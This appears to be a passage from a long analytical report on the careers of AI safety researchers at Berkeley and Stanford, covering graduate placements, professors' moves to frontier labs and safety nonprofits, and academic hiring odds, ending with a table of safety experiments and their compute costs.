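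Two of the five were becoming professors, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira at UCLA and Haozhi Qi at Chicago, though Qi also had a job at Amazon. The other three had fellowships or postdocs. Kunhe Yang was moving to Stanford. Her advisor, Nika Haghtalab, is a CHAI affiliate, so at least one graduate loosely connected to Berkeley's safety community stayed in academia that year. Eve Fleisig, who designs tests for the harms language models can do to different kinds of users, was going to Princeton as a postdoc.

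None of the 37 graduates in the class named a safety nonprofit as their destination. Some may still have gone to one, since 15 had no definite plans, but the responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the spinouts are emptying Berkeley's AI groups.

None of the 37 people in the class names Jacob Steinhardt as an advisor, so the class doesn't show where his students went. His would be the most interesting Berkeley group to count after CHAI, because he is a spinout founder himself. The only former student of his in these figures is Hendrycks, whom CHAI's list already includes. One student is too few to describe the group, and Hendrycks is a poor guide to what the rest did, because people who found well-known organizations are the easiest to trace.

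### Stanford

The evidence from Stanford is thin. The best of it comes from Sadigh's group, ILIAD, whose *People* page gives dates and next jobs for ten former doctoral students, all of whom left between 2022 and 2026.

One graduate, the former CHAI postdoc Bıyık, became a professor. Three went to frontier labs, Minae Kwon and Andy Shih to Anthropic and Priya Sundaresan to Google DeepMind. The remaining six went to other firms, including the robot maker Figure AI, the coding company Cursor and the trading firm Citadel Securities. None went to a safety nonprofit. As at CHAI, the postdocs were more likely to become professors. Two of the three did, at UCLA and Virginia Tech.

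These people are only loosely comparable to Russell's students. Most of the group's current students describe their interests as robot learning or human-robot interaction, and people in those fields may never have considered working at a nonprofit like CAIS. Their research subject may explain the absence of nonprofits from the list better than their university does.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists only its current people, so its website can't provide a wider sample of graduates. The center also defines safety broadly. Several of its doctoral candidates work on navigation for the Moon and satellite positioning in cities, and only one has a research description that mentions alignment. Even a complete record of where they all went would therefore be of little use for tracking graduates who do the kind of research that CHAI or the spinouts do.

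Marco Pavone, one of the center's affiliated professors, runs a group whose Stanford ASL alumni page lists people at MIT, Simon Fraser University and the University of Texas at Austin, and others at OpenAI and NASA. The page gives no dates and doesn't distinguish students from postdocs, so these alumni can't be included in the count. But it suggests that at least one Stanford group close to safety has sent several people to universities.

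For contrast, Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* covers a robot-learning group with no special connection to safety. The first ten doctoral alumni it lists all went to companies or startups, including four to Google or Google DeepMind and one to OpenAI. A Stanford research group can therefore send almost all its doctoral students to industry without any safety nonprofit being involved.

| Group | People | Professors | Other university posts | Safety nonprofits | Frontier labs | Other firms |
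|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, including the three recent graduates | 18 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Sadigh's group at Stanford | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Berkeley AI class of 2026, those with definite plans | 22 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Zhu and Lauffer appear in both Berkeley rows. The frontier-lab figure for the class of 2026 includes one person going to xAI. The CHAI row mostly shows where people work now, while the other two rows show where they went next, and this difference affects any comparison with national figures.

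### New AI doctorates in general

Safety graduates are entering a job market that has already shifted toward industry. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went to industry and 41.6% to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia.

Since then the balance has moved back somewhat. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts industry's share at 62.75% and academia's at 31.59% for 2024. It also gives industry's share as 65%, down from 77% in 2022, but those figures exclude people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some "other" situation.

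Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while universities increased their hiring from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from academia.

It does challenge the claim about new graduates, but it doesn't cover professors who leave in mid-career, and "academia" presumably includes postdocs, many of whom will later join companies. The recovery may also have been brief. The underlying data come from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys university computing departments every year. Its newer figures cover doctorates in all of computing, not just AI. Among 63 departments that reported every year, CRA's *Doctoral Programs* shows academia's share peaking at 40.1% in 2024 and falling to 33.1% in 2025, while industry's rose from 54.8% to 61.4%.

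Although the share entering academia fell, the number may have fallen by only about 4%, because the same departments awarded 16.1% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. This estimate assumes that graduates with known jobs are typical of the rest. That is fairly uncertain, because across all the American departments in the 2025 survey, the employer of more than a quarter of new doctorates was unknown.

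### What AI graduates used to want

An older survey suggests that many AI doctoral students began their degrees interested in an academic career. In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked American programs between 2014 and 2018. When asked which careers had interested them most when they started, 80% chose American academia and 60% the American private sector (they could give up to three answers). When surveyed in late 2019 and early 2020, just over half worked in academia and 38% in the private sector.

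Only 34% of them would consider a job at a nonprofit, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter for a nonprofit job. They liked nonprofits' social impact and colleagues but not the pay.

Academics were probably overrepresented in the survey. Only 11% of the people Aiken and colleagues invited completed it, and professors and postdocs are probably more willing than others to fill in a researcher's questionnaire. The AI Index's figures also suggest that academics were overrepresented. Of the people who earned AI doctorates from 2014 to 2018 and went to industry, government or academia, only about 32% took a first job in academia, well below the survey's "just over half". But some of the gap could come from the survey's focus on top-ranked programs, or from people who moved back to universities later.

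The survey also predates most of the spinouts, so respondents would have understood "nonprofit" to mean something rather different from a well-funded AI lab near the Berkeley campus. The 34% describes AI graduates before these jobs appeared and doesn't measure how attractive the jobs are now.

### Whether safety graduates are different

National surveys record people's first jobs, so a fair comparison needs the first jobs of CHAI's former students too. Several of them went to a university before joining their present employer. Gates's entry lists a postdoc at Stanford, Gilbert's lists one at Cornell Tech, and Milli's lists one on an Open Philanthropy grant. With Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell, that makes five of the original 15 who seem to have gone to a university first, or six if Fisac's time at Waymo is ignored.

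Five of 15 is 33%, almost exactly the national share for 2024. The match is partly luck, because it depends on counting Gates and Gilbert, whose doctorates in neuroscience and machine ethics would probably be missed by a survey of computing departments. Without them, the figure is three of 13, or 23%. That is still well within what chance would produce if safety graduates chose universities as often as everyone else. Over the whole period, CHAI's students do not seem unusually reluctant to stay in academia.

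CHAI's recent graduates might be less likely than other new AI PhDs to take a university job first. Of the ten who left from 2022 on, including Emmons, Zhu and Lauffer, only Milli appears to have done so. Nationally, about 27% of new AI PhDs did so from 2022 to 2024. This is weak evidence of a difference, because at the national rate, a group of ten would include one or none about one time in five. The seven students who are probably finishing now could settle the question either way.

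CHAI clearly stands out in the share of its graduates who work at nonprofits, which is a third of the 15. The national surveys have no separate category for nonprofits, so a researcher at FAR.AI would count under either "industry" or "other", and "other" is tiny. But in the survey by Aiken and colleagues, academia and the private sector together accounted for about nine tenths of jobs, which leaves roughly a tenth for nonprofits, government and everything else. CHAI's nonprofit share is at least three times that. If its share going to universities is about average, its share going to companies must be below average, and only about six of the 15 (40%) seem to have gone to a company first, against nearly 63% nationally. This is what we would expect if the refuge view were right, but 15 people are too few to establish it, and where they went doesn't show where they would have gone otherwise.

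Safety graduates who join companies also choose different ones from their peers, usually one of a handful of frontier labs. Of the ten people from CHAI at companies, eight are at frontier labs. Of the 15 other members of Berkeley's class of 2026 who were heading for companies, two were going to frontier labs and one had an unnamed employer. Most of the rest were going to robotics firms, self-driving projects, chip makers and startups.

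Of the 28 former doctoral students from CHAI and Sadigh's group, 19 went to companies, including 11 to frontier labs. Four became professors. Five went to safety nonprofits, and three of those five joined a spinout. About six times as many graduates went to companies as to spinouts.

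## Which professors have left, gone on leave or arrived

Since late 2023, at least eight Berkeley and Stanford professors have taken a job elsewhere or spent time on leave, and five of them supervise safety research.

| Professor | University and field | Destination | Date | Terms | Safety supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley, alignment and robotics | Google DeepMind | Announced December 2023 | Leave | Yes |
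| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, reliable machine learning | Transluce | 2024 | Double post | Yes |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley, AI security | Meta | Announced June 2026 | Not public | Yes |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley, algorithms | Anthropic | July 2026 | Leave | No |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford, AI security | Meta | July 2026 | Not public | Yes |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford, human-robot interaction | Not stated | Until May 2027 | Partial leave | Yes |
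| Andrew Hall | Stanford business school, political economy | Not stated | 2026 | Away this year | No |
| Chad Jones | Stanford business school, economics | Not stated | 2026 | Away this year | No |

None of these eight moves is a confirmed resignation, so the two universities' faculty lists would show almost no change since 2023.

The table probably leaves some people out, since professors on leave have no particular reason to announce it. It also includes some who matter little to this question. Nelson designs algorithms for very large datasets, so Berkeley loses a theorist during his leave, but not a safety supervisor. The table includes Hall and Jones because The News International named them in its article on Stanford's worries about AI labs, without giving their destinations.

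### Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan was the first of the five safety supervisors to go. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a short talk that FAR.AI published, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She had been a professor for eight years. She said AI had become more capable, so it was time for her to "contribute alignment work in industry as well".

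She did not mention data, compute or a budget, which ifanr gives as reasons without citing a source. The rest of her talk suggests how both accounts could be true.

Dragan studies how a machine can infer what a person wants from what the person does or says. The usual method assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they mostly choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and infers the goals that would best explain their choices. But people aren't noisily rational, and Dragan described theoretical results in which even a tiny error in the model of the person, if it falls in the wrong place, makes the inferred goals catastrophically wrong. A better model of the person does guarantee a better estimate of the goals under a fairly mild mathematical assumption about human behavior, but she thought that assumption was probably not quite true.

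The field needs better models of people. Dragan said she had long been trying to build them, with little progress, and was excited about using what large AI models have already learned about human behavior. She didn't give this as a reason for moving, but Google's models would be obviously useful for that research.

She also used the talk to recruit. Google DeepMind was expanding its safety work in the Bay Area, where she would be based, and she invited anyone interested to get in touch. Two former students in the audience, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac, were by then running their own alignment groups. Several more recent CHAI students, including Scott Emmons and Niklas Lauffer, have chosen Google DeepMind instead. They may not have gone there because of her, but a professor who moves to a lab can keep hiring from her old department.

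Three years on, Dragan apparently still holds her Berkeley post but has not returned to it. FAR.AI's profile, *Anca Dragan*, lists her as both a Google DeepMind director and an associate professor at Berkeley, though it could be out of date. She has continued some research with Berkeley colleagues and co-wrote two 2025 papers with Steinhardt.

### Song, Koyejo and Virtue AI

In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that sells AI security tools to businesses, along with other members of its team. Dawn Song was a professor at Berkeley, Sanmi Koyejo was a professor at Stanford, and the third founder, Bo Li, came from the University of Illinois. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), an internal memo said Meta needed to keep its products and increasingly capable AI agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy".

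Berkeley's loss of Song is comparable to its loss of Dragan. Song helped supervise Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, made her a senior fellow in 2025, and its profile *Dawn Song* lists AI safety and security first among her research interests. At Meta, she and Li report to Nat Friedman, an executive in its Superintelligence Labs.

Koyejo reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Before he left, one of his doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source model. It was unclear in July whether Koyejo would keep teaching or go on full leave, according to Zhang's summary of The Information's reporting. It is also unclear whether Song is still teaching or on full leave, because neither Axios nor Zhang gives the terms of her absence from Berkeley.

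Virtue AI complicates the distinction between spinouts and frontier labs. University professors founded it, and its products include guardrails for running AI systems and automated attacks that find weaknesses in them. Under a broad definition of safety, it counts as a commercial safety spinout. One could then argue that a spinout first drew Song and Koyejo partly out of their universities, and Meta then drew them the rest of the way out.

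The startup may have contributed to both moves, since a company that hires a startup's founders and staff gets a team that already works together, and the founders are used to splitting their time. But running the startup doesn't seem to have stopped either Song or Koyejo from being a professor. Schmidt Sciences listed Song as a Berkeley professor in 2025, and Koyejo was supervising at least one substantial project before he left. Their moves to Meta put their teaching in doubt, so it makes more sense to count both as losses to a frontier lab than as losses to a spinout.

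### What Steinhardt still does at Berkeley

Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest case of a spinout drawing on a sitting professor. He has run Transluce since 2024 and seems to have kept his research group at Berkeley. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography on the website of LawZero, another AI safety nonprofit, describes him as both Transluce's chief executive and the head of a leading AI research group at Berkeley.

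MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* also describes him as holding posts in statistics and computer science at Berkeley and belonging to two research groups there, but MATS lists him under Transluce. It calls him an assistant professor, while the Hertz Foundation calls him an associate professor. The MATS text may well have been written before a promotion, so it is weaker evidence of what he does now.

None of these biographies covers his courses, the number of his students or how he divides his week. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* is a little more informative, listing 80 publications, several from 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 entry, Steinhardt, Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen train language models to describe another model's internal activity in plain words. In another, he, Erik Jones and Dragan show that somebody can do harm by combining AI models that are each safe individually. In a third, he works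 with Dragan, Berkeley professor Dan Klein and others to teach language models to express open-ended uncertainty.

That is roughly what you would expect if he still supervises students. It doesn't prove that he has taken a new one since 2024, because a conference paper often appears a year or more after the work began, and a student who joined in 2021 would still have been publishing in 2025. The papers will be much better evidence in a few years. If new Berkeley students stop appearing among his co-authors around 2028, he probably stopped recruiting soon after he founded Transluce.

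Steinhardt most likely still supervises some people, but fewer than he would have without Transluce, because running a nonprofit is close to a full-time job. Even if he has halved his intake, his group at Berkeley would take perhaps one fewer new doctoral student every two years.

Berkeley is used to professors running organizations on the side, and Song was also running a company. As a professor's side venture, Transluce differs from an ordinary startup mostly because it has no shareholders.

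### The Atlantic's count

A rough count by The Atlantic in 2026 found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to ifanr. The magazine also counted at least 22 professors who had moved to AI companies that year.

The figure of 80 is the number of people at the companies. Some may have given up their professorships many years ago, so universities may not have lost all 80 recently. They also aren't all AI researchers. ifanr describes Anthropic recruiting physicists, economists and philosophers, and OpenAI recruiting people who study black holes, string theory and pure mathematics.

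The count of 22 departures is more useful because it gives a rate. ifanr's article appeared at the end of July, so if the count covered the first seven months of the year, the pace was nearly 40 a year. Gofman and Jin's older count of AI faculty averaged about 14 a year. The two counts cover different fields and employers, so departures may not have nearly tripled. But the counts fit Joey Gonzalez's impression that more colleagues are leaving.

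Berkeley and Stanford account for only some of these departures. Zhang names four professors from The Information's list for 2026, and one came from Stanford and none from Berkeley, though the four don't include Song or Nelson. Companies also recruit from universities with far fewer safety nonprofits nearby. Rahul Jain went on leave from the University of Southern California to Google DeepMind in March, and OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke. If nonprofits in Berkeley were the cause, one would expect the departures to be much more concentrated nearby.

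### Who leaves, and what they publish afterwards

The best data on moves out of universities come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the working paper on 42,000 researchers. For 2001 to 2021, it links a large database of academic papers and their authors to confidential US Census data. The Census data show people's employers and earnings every quarter and cover over 95% of private-sector employment. People entered the linked data when they published their first paper, and counted as AI researchers if they had published more in AI and closely related fields than in any other.

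To match the records, the researchers looked for people with both the right name and the right employer, since a name and a university aren't enough to identify someone. They matched 63% of the author-and-paper pairs. These records are useful because researchers who join companies often stop publishing, so papers alone often don't show where they went.

By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. The rate was much higher among those under 40, rising from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

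Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017. After that year, the increase among younger researchers came from moves to large, old companies. The rate of moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed flat. Most safety nonprofits are small and new, so they would be among the other firms.

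Akcigit and colleagues then studied how researchers' output changes after they move to a company. People who leave for companies may differ from people who stay, perhaps because they are more ambitious or were already losing interest in papers. So the study compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers of the same age and in the same field who moved between universities in the same year. It compared the gap in output between the two groups in each of the three years after the move with the gap in the year before it.

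Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than the comparison implied they would have if they hadn't moved. Their chance of publishing any paper in a year was 30 percentage points lower. They took out 530% more patents, but from a low base, and their chance of having any patent in a year rose by only six percentage points. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move, which makes it more plausible that the move caused the change.

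These findings support the worry that open research suffers when people join companies. They are much weaker evidence about the spinouts, because the paper counts every employer outside higher education as "industry". A researcher who left Berkeley for a nonprofit that publishes nearly everything would be in the same category as one who left for Meta. The 65% is an average dominated by companies, so applying it to Transluce would be a mistake.

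The output figures cover people who moved between 2004 and 2018, and the employment data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before four of the five nonprofit spinouts had properly started. The rates therefore probably understate what has happened since. The data also include doctoral students and part-time teachers, who leave universities far more readily than professors do.

They are still useful as a rough benchmark. At 3.4% a year, a group of ten professors would lose one about every three years. Berkeley and Stanford have perhaps ten professors who supervise a good deal of safety research, and three of them went to frontier labs between December 2023 and July 2026. That looks fast, particularly as the rate for professors alone should be lower than 3.4%. But the numbers are small, and two of the three left together from one startup, so it could also be chance.

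### Whether people on leave return

According to The News International, Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, and longer for government jobs. A professor who took all the private-sector leave available over a 35-year career would be away for ten years. A spokeswoman for Stanford's business school said that ties with industry complemented the university's mission, but the dean worried about losing people.

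If Koyejo has taken this kind of leave, he will have to choose between Stanford and Meta by about July 2028.

Some professors come back. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to run Google Cloud's AI work and returned in under two years. Akcigit and colleagues mention her as an early example of academics moving to companies. In their other examples, by contrast, Geoffrey Hinton became an emeritus professor at Toronto when he joined Google, and Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time academic work at New York University to direct Meta's AI research.

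In Akcigit and colleagues' data, 70% of movers stayed in industry, so at most 30% returned. At that rate, about one of Dragan, Song and Koyejo would come back. Professors on leave probably return more often than other movers, but the labs' advantage in compute has grown since 2021, and Dragan's three years away are consistent with Gonzalez's pessimism.

Whether professors return matters less if they keep a university post while working elsewhere. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR often let established academics keep part-time university posts, where they continued to teach and train graduate students. Koyejo now works at FAIR, so there is a precedent for him to keep a part-time post at Stanford if both he and the university want that. Akcigit and colleagues also found that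 a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs after 2017. They think they missed much of this income because their records don't include consulting.

Stanford may be more flexible about part-time posts than Stefano Ermon's account suggests. Dorsa Sadigh is on partial leave until May 2027. Her students presumably see less of her during that time, but she remains their advisor.

### Arrivals and converts

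The clearest arrival is Sayash Kapoor, who is due to join Berkeley in 2027. He studies how to test AI systems properly and is well known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper with Steinhardt and many others on building rigorous tests for AI agents (listed in ML Anthology). Independent testing is part of making AI systems reliable and open to inspection, so he should count as safety faculty. He won't directly replace Dragan, because a student who wants to work on inferring human goals would still need to look elsewhere.

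A university can also gain a safety supervisor when a professor already on the faculty changes subject, as at least two have at Berkeley. Song built her reputation in computer security before AI safety became one of her main interests. Dragan began by working on robots that couldn't pick things up, and has said that robotics was partly "an excuse to do alignment in the near term".

At Stanford, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto joined Steinhardt and others on a 2025 paper about AI agents that draw out particular behaviors from language models. Klein's paper with Steinhardt and Dragan is a similar example at Berkeley. Students with safety projects can approach these language-processing professors too, though one paper doesn't make them safety professors. The departments have over a hundred professors between them, and many could take up safety work this way sooner than a faculty search could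 fill a post.

Unfortunately, the same skills make converts attractive to companies. Both Song and Dragan are now at frontier labs.

### How much supervision has gone, and where

The loss can be roughly estimated from the seven professors at the two universities with the clearest records of supervising safety research: Stuart Russell, Dragan, Song and Steinhardt at Berkeley, and Liang, Koyejo and Sadigh at Stanford. If each would normally take one new doctoral student a year, they would take seven in total. That total would fall to three if Russell and Liang carried on as before, Steinhardt and Sadigh took half as many, and Dragan, Song and Koyejo, who are at frontier labs, took none.

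Frontier labs account for three of the four faculty positions lost. Transluce accounts for half a position, and Sadigh's partial leave for the other half. On these assumptions, the nonprofit spinouts account for an eighth of the loss.

That share depends most on the assumption about Steinhardt, though the nonprofits are not the main cause in any of the following cases. If he has stopped taking students altogether, Transluce's share rises to one place in 4.5, or 22%. If Song and Koyejo have also kept half their university work, it rises to 29%. If Steinhardt supervises as much as before, the nonprofits' share is zero.

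The fall from seven to three is less certain, because the count leaves out everyone who supervises an occasional safety project. Hashimoto or Klein might also take a student who would once have gone to Song. Kapoor could add a place from 2027, and Sadigh's half should come back that year. But new supervisors take time to build a group, and students choosing an advisor in 2026 cannot wait for them. Safety supervision at the two universities has very probably shrunk since 2023, and most of the missing supervisors are at Google DeepMind and Meta.

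## Whether the leavers would otherwise have become professors

Most doctoral graduates cannot become professors at research universities, because each professor trains many people and vacates only one post. A professor with six students who each take six years graduates about one a year, or 25 over a 25-year career. If the number of professorships stays the same, one of those 25 can take over the post. The other 24 will work somewhere else, whether or not AI safety spinouts exist.

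### How growth changes the odds

A growing department hires to fill new posts as well as to replace retirees. Suppose the faculty grows at a steady rate g and every professor stays for T years. The department then hires g/(1 − e^(−gT)) people a year for each professor it has. With no growth, this is 1/T, or 4% for a 25-year career. The share of graduates who can get a post is the hiring rate divided by the number of doctorates each professor produces a year.

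| Faculty growth per year | New hires per 100 professors | Odds if each professor graduates one student a year | Odds if each graduates 0.45 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 11 |
| 2% | 5.1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 9 |
| 4% | 6.3 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 7 |
| 8% | 9.3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 5 |

The 0.45 is the median for computing departments in 2025, according to CRA. At that rate, a professor trains about 11 people in 25 years. Groups at Berkeley and Stanford probably train closer to one a year, but their graduates compete for posts everywhere, so the last column better reflects the whole market.

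A young subject can grow much faster than this. If the number of safety professorships doubled every five years, about one in seven safety graduates could become a safety professor, even if each professor graduated one student a year. In CHAI's known record, three out of 18 became professors, or one in six.

CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* gives the latest results of the Taulbee Survey, its annual survey of computing departments. In the departments that reported every year, the tenure-track faculty grew by about 4% a year from 2020 to 2024, then shrank by nearly 5% in 2025. The numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell, for the first time in that period.

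The surveyed departments hired 303 assistant professors in 2025. About a third of those whose background is known came from other schools. If most of these were already professors, roughly 200 of the hires were new professors, or about one for every eleven of the 2,198 new doctorates. This ratio is approximate because slightly different sets of departments answered the questions about hiring and doctorates, and some of the new professors had graduated years earlier or abroad.

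Graduates' odds of becoming professors may improve. Departments expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, though such plans often slip. New enrollment in computer science doctorates in 2025 was about 16% below its 2021 peak, which should mean fewer graduates in the early 2030s, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

### Openings in AI

AI graduates have better prospects than those averages suggest. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, counted 865 tenure-track computer science posts at 423 institutions for 2024. By 2026 the number had fallen by about a third, to 588, according to Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*. But 29% of the 2026 posts, or about 170, were in AI, machine learning or data mining, the highest share on record. Academic Jobs is a recruitment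 site summarizing someone else's count, so its figures are less reliable than Wills's, although the fall it reports is consistent with his total.

About 460 new AI PhDs in the 2024 Taulbee data had known jobs, and 145 of them went to universities. If departments fill 78% of the 170 posts, which is the overall rate for assistant professor posts, and a third of those filled go to people moving between universities, nearly 90 remain for newcomers. That would be one professorship for every five new AI PhDs, and more than one for every two who stay in academia. Some of the posts are at colleges that don't award doctorates, and foreign graduates and people from neighboring fields also compete for them, but the odds are still much better than one in 25.

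Candidates apply to many places at once, so professorships at Johns Hopkins can draw "hundreds" of applicants even if there are few candidates per post overall. If 400 people each applied for 50 of the 170 posts, each post would attract about 118 applications on average, even though there were fewer than three candidates per post.

Stanford University's November 2026 advertisement, *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor*, invites applications for a junior post from every area of computer science, so the job could go to a safety researcher or to someone who works on databases. Stanford has also cut 363 staff, according to Academic Jobs, but that doesn't necessarily limit the hiring of professors. Berkeley is still adding people in AI safety, with Sayash Kapoor due to arrive in 2027.

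A squeeze on hiring can favor AI, as it did at Harvard. The university froze hiring in 2025 after federal funding cuts. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, report that the dean of science won new posts during the freeze by proposing searches on AI themes. He told department chairs it was their only chance of getting people in within a year. A week later Harvard announced 25 tenure-track searches across its main faculty, according to Gerstein (2026), in *Harvard FAS Launches 25 Faculty Searches, Loosening Hiring Freeze*. The AI-themed posts are mostly for people who will apply AI to statistics, biology or ecology, so they would suit few of CHAI's graduates.

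Philosophy departments are hiring too. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen advertised tenure-track posts in the philosophy of AI in the fall of 2026, including Purdue and Georgia Tech. One department chair told Palmer that administrators approve AI posts when they will approve little else. But Cameron Buckner, who holds a chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida, said half his friends in the field had already gone to big tech companies. A few safety researchers with a background in ethics could apply for the philosophy posts, but most computer scientists could not, and a philosopher is rarely the right supervisor for a thesis on neural networks.

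### Could the leavers have won these posts?

The Taulbee results count against a strong version of the overflow view, which is that the spinouts mostly hire people for whom universities had no room. Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and left 85 of the posts empty. When departments explained why posts at any level had stayed empty, 46% said candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21% said they had found nobody suitable.

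So departments had posts for more people, at least for the candidates they most wanted. But the refused offers don't prove that these candidates chose companies, because someone with five faculty offers turns down four of them even if they become a professor.

Companies also seem to recruit people universities would want. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online job histories to trace the careers of about 150,000 people who published computer science papers. Among those with doctorates, 26% of the 2005 graduates held tenure-track posts three years after graduating, compared with 15% of the 2020 graduates. Between the same two classes, the share working at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments.

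The spinouts can explain very little of this decline, since only one of the five existed before 2021. At the current rate of 15%, one would expect 2.7 of CHAI's 18 graduates to have become professors, and three have. At the 2005 rate, it would be between four and five. If the spinouts had diverted many future professors from CHAI, one would expect its share to be below 15%, although graduates of a famous group at Berkeley should probably do better than average anyway.

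Before moving, the people who joined the six companies had published more than those who took tenure-track posts, and almost twice as much in the central areas of AI. Departments also look at teaching, references and fit, so some of them may not have been able to become professors. But it would be a mistake to treat them as people who had failed to get academic jobs.

Miserocchi and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of companies' demand from researchers' own preferences, because someone who publishes a lot of AI papers may have wanted a company job all along. They looked at about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its rejected papers and referees' scores, so the team could compare people whose papers were similarly good but had different luck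 in review.

ICLR's referees score papers from one to ten. The conference accepted more than 80% of papers averaging above 6.5 and rejected most of those averaging below 5, but editors had a lot of influence over the decisions in between. In a 2014 experiment at another top conference, NeurIPS, a second group of editors rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Miserocchi and colleagues gave extra weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones, until the two groups matched on typical and lowest referee scores, age, education, publications and job history. They then compared how each group's jobs changed after the decision.

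Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about three percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. For people already working in academia, it was about two points.

Having a paper accepted affected men and women differently, either because they responded differently or because employers treated them differently. Among male students and postdocs, it raised the chance of a job at one of the six companies but not the chance of a tenure-track post. Women whose papers were accepted were about seven percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track one to two years later, but had no lasting advantage in getting jobs at the companies. The comparison included only 728 women, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

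An accepted paper ought to help someone get either a company job or a professorship. For men, it led to more company jobs but no increase in professorships, which is hard to explain by job preferences alone. Companies were presumably using the conference to find people early. But the study doesn't show that these men would otherwise have become professors, since they might have joined smaller companies instead. It also doesn't measure recruitment by OpenAI, Anthropic or any nonprofit, because none of them is among the six companies studied.

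Universities did lose some open research when people moved. Five years after joining one of the six companies, people were publishing 57% fewer papers than expected from a comparison with new tenure-track academics. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this removes about 1,050 AI papers a year from the public literature. They warn that the estimate is too high if people had been publishing unusually fast in order to get recruited. Those who moved also became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, so the loss of important AI work may be smaller than the drop in the number of papers.

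None of this shows whether particular founders could have had academic careers. Andrew Critch had academic job offers, and Jacob Steinhardt already had an academic post. Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks founded their organizations so soon after their doctorates that they may never have applied for academic jobs.

Many people seem to decide against academia before any university can decide whether to hire them. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers says he followed the academic track partly to postpone the decision, because people commonly think it's easier to move from academia to industry than back. Most of the industry people he knew had never seriously considered academia. *AI x-risk reduction*, by a safety researcher who chose a university, gives reasons that many of the leavers wouldn't share, such as disliking coding and preferring to manage other people. If most leavers resemble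 Zellers's acquaintances, they were very unlikely to become professors, even if they were good enough.

### Research that needs a lab's computers

Some researchers leave because they can't do the work they want on campus. If ifanr's account is right, Anca Dragan is one example, since she wanted more data and compute. Such people would probably leave even if no spinout existed, so it helps to know which safety experiments universities can't run.

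| Experiment | What it takes | Possible at a university? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical work on off switches or on inferring people's goals | Little or no compute | Yes |
| Testing a released model by asking it questions | Usage fees | Yes |
| Looking inside an open model, or planting a flaw in it to study | The model's files and a few chips | Usually |
| Training many large models from scratch to see when a bad habit appears | Hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks | Rarely |
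| Looking inside a closed model, or testing an unreleased one for dangerous abilities | A frontier lab's permission | Only with special access |

Training a model takes far more computation than adjusting one. It takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 32 billion parameters and six trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, one chip would need about 800,000 hours. A group with 100 of these chips would need about eleven months.

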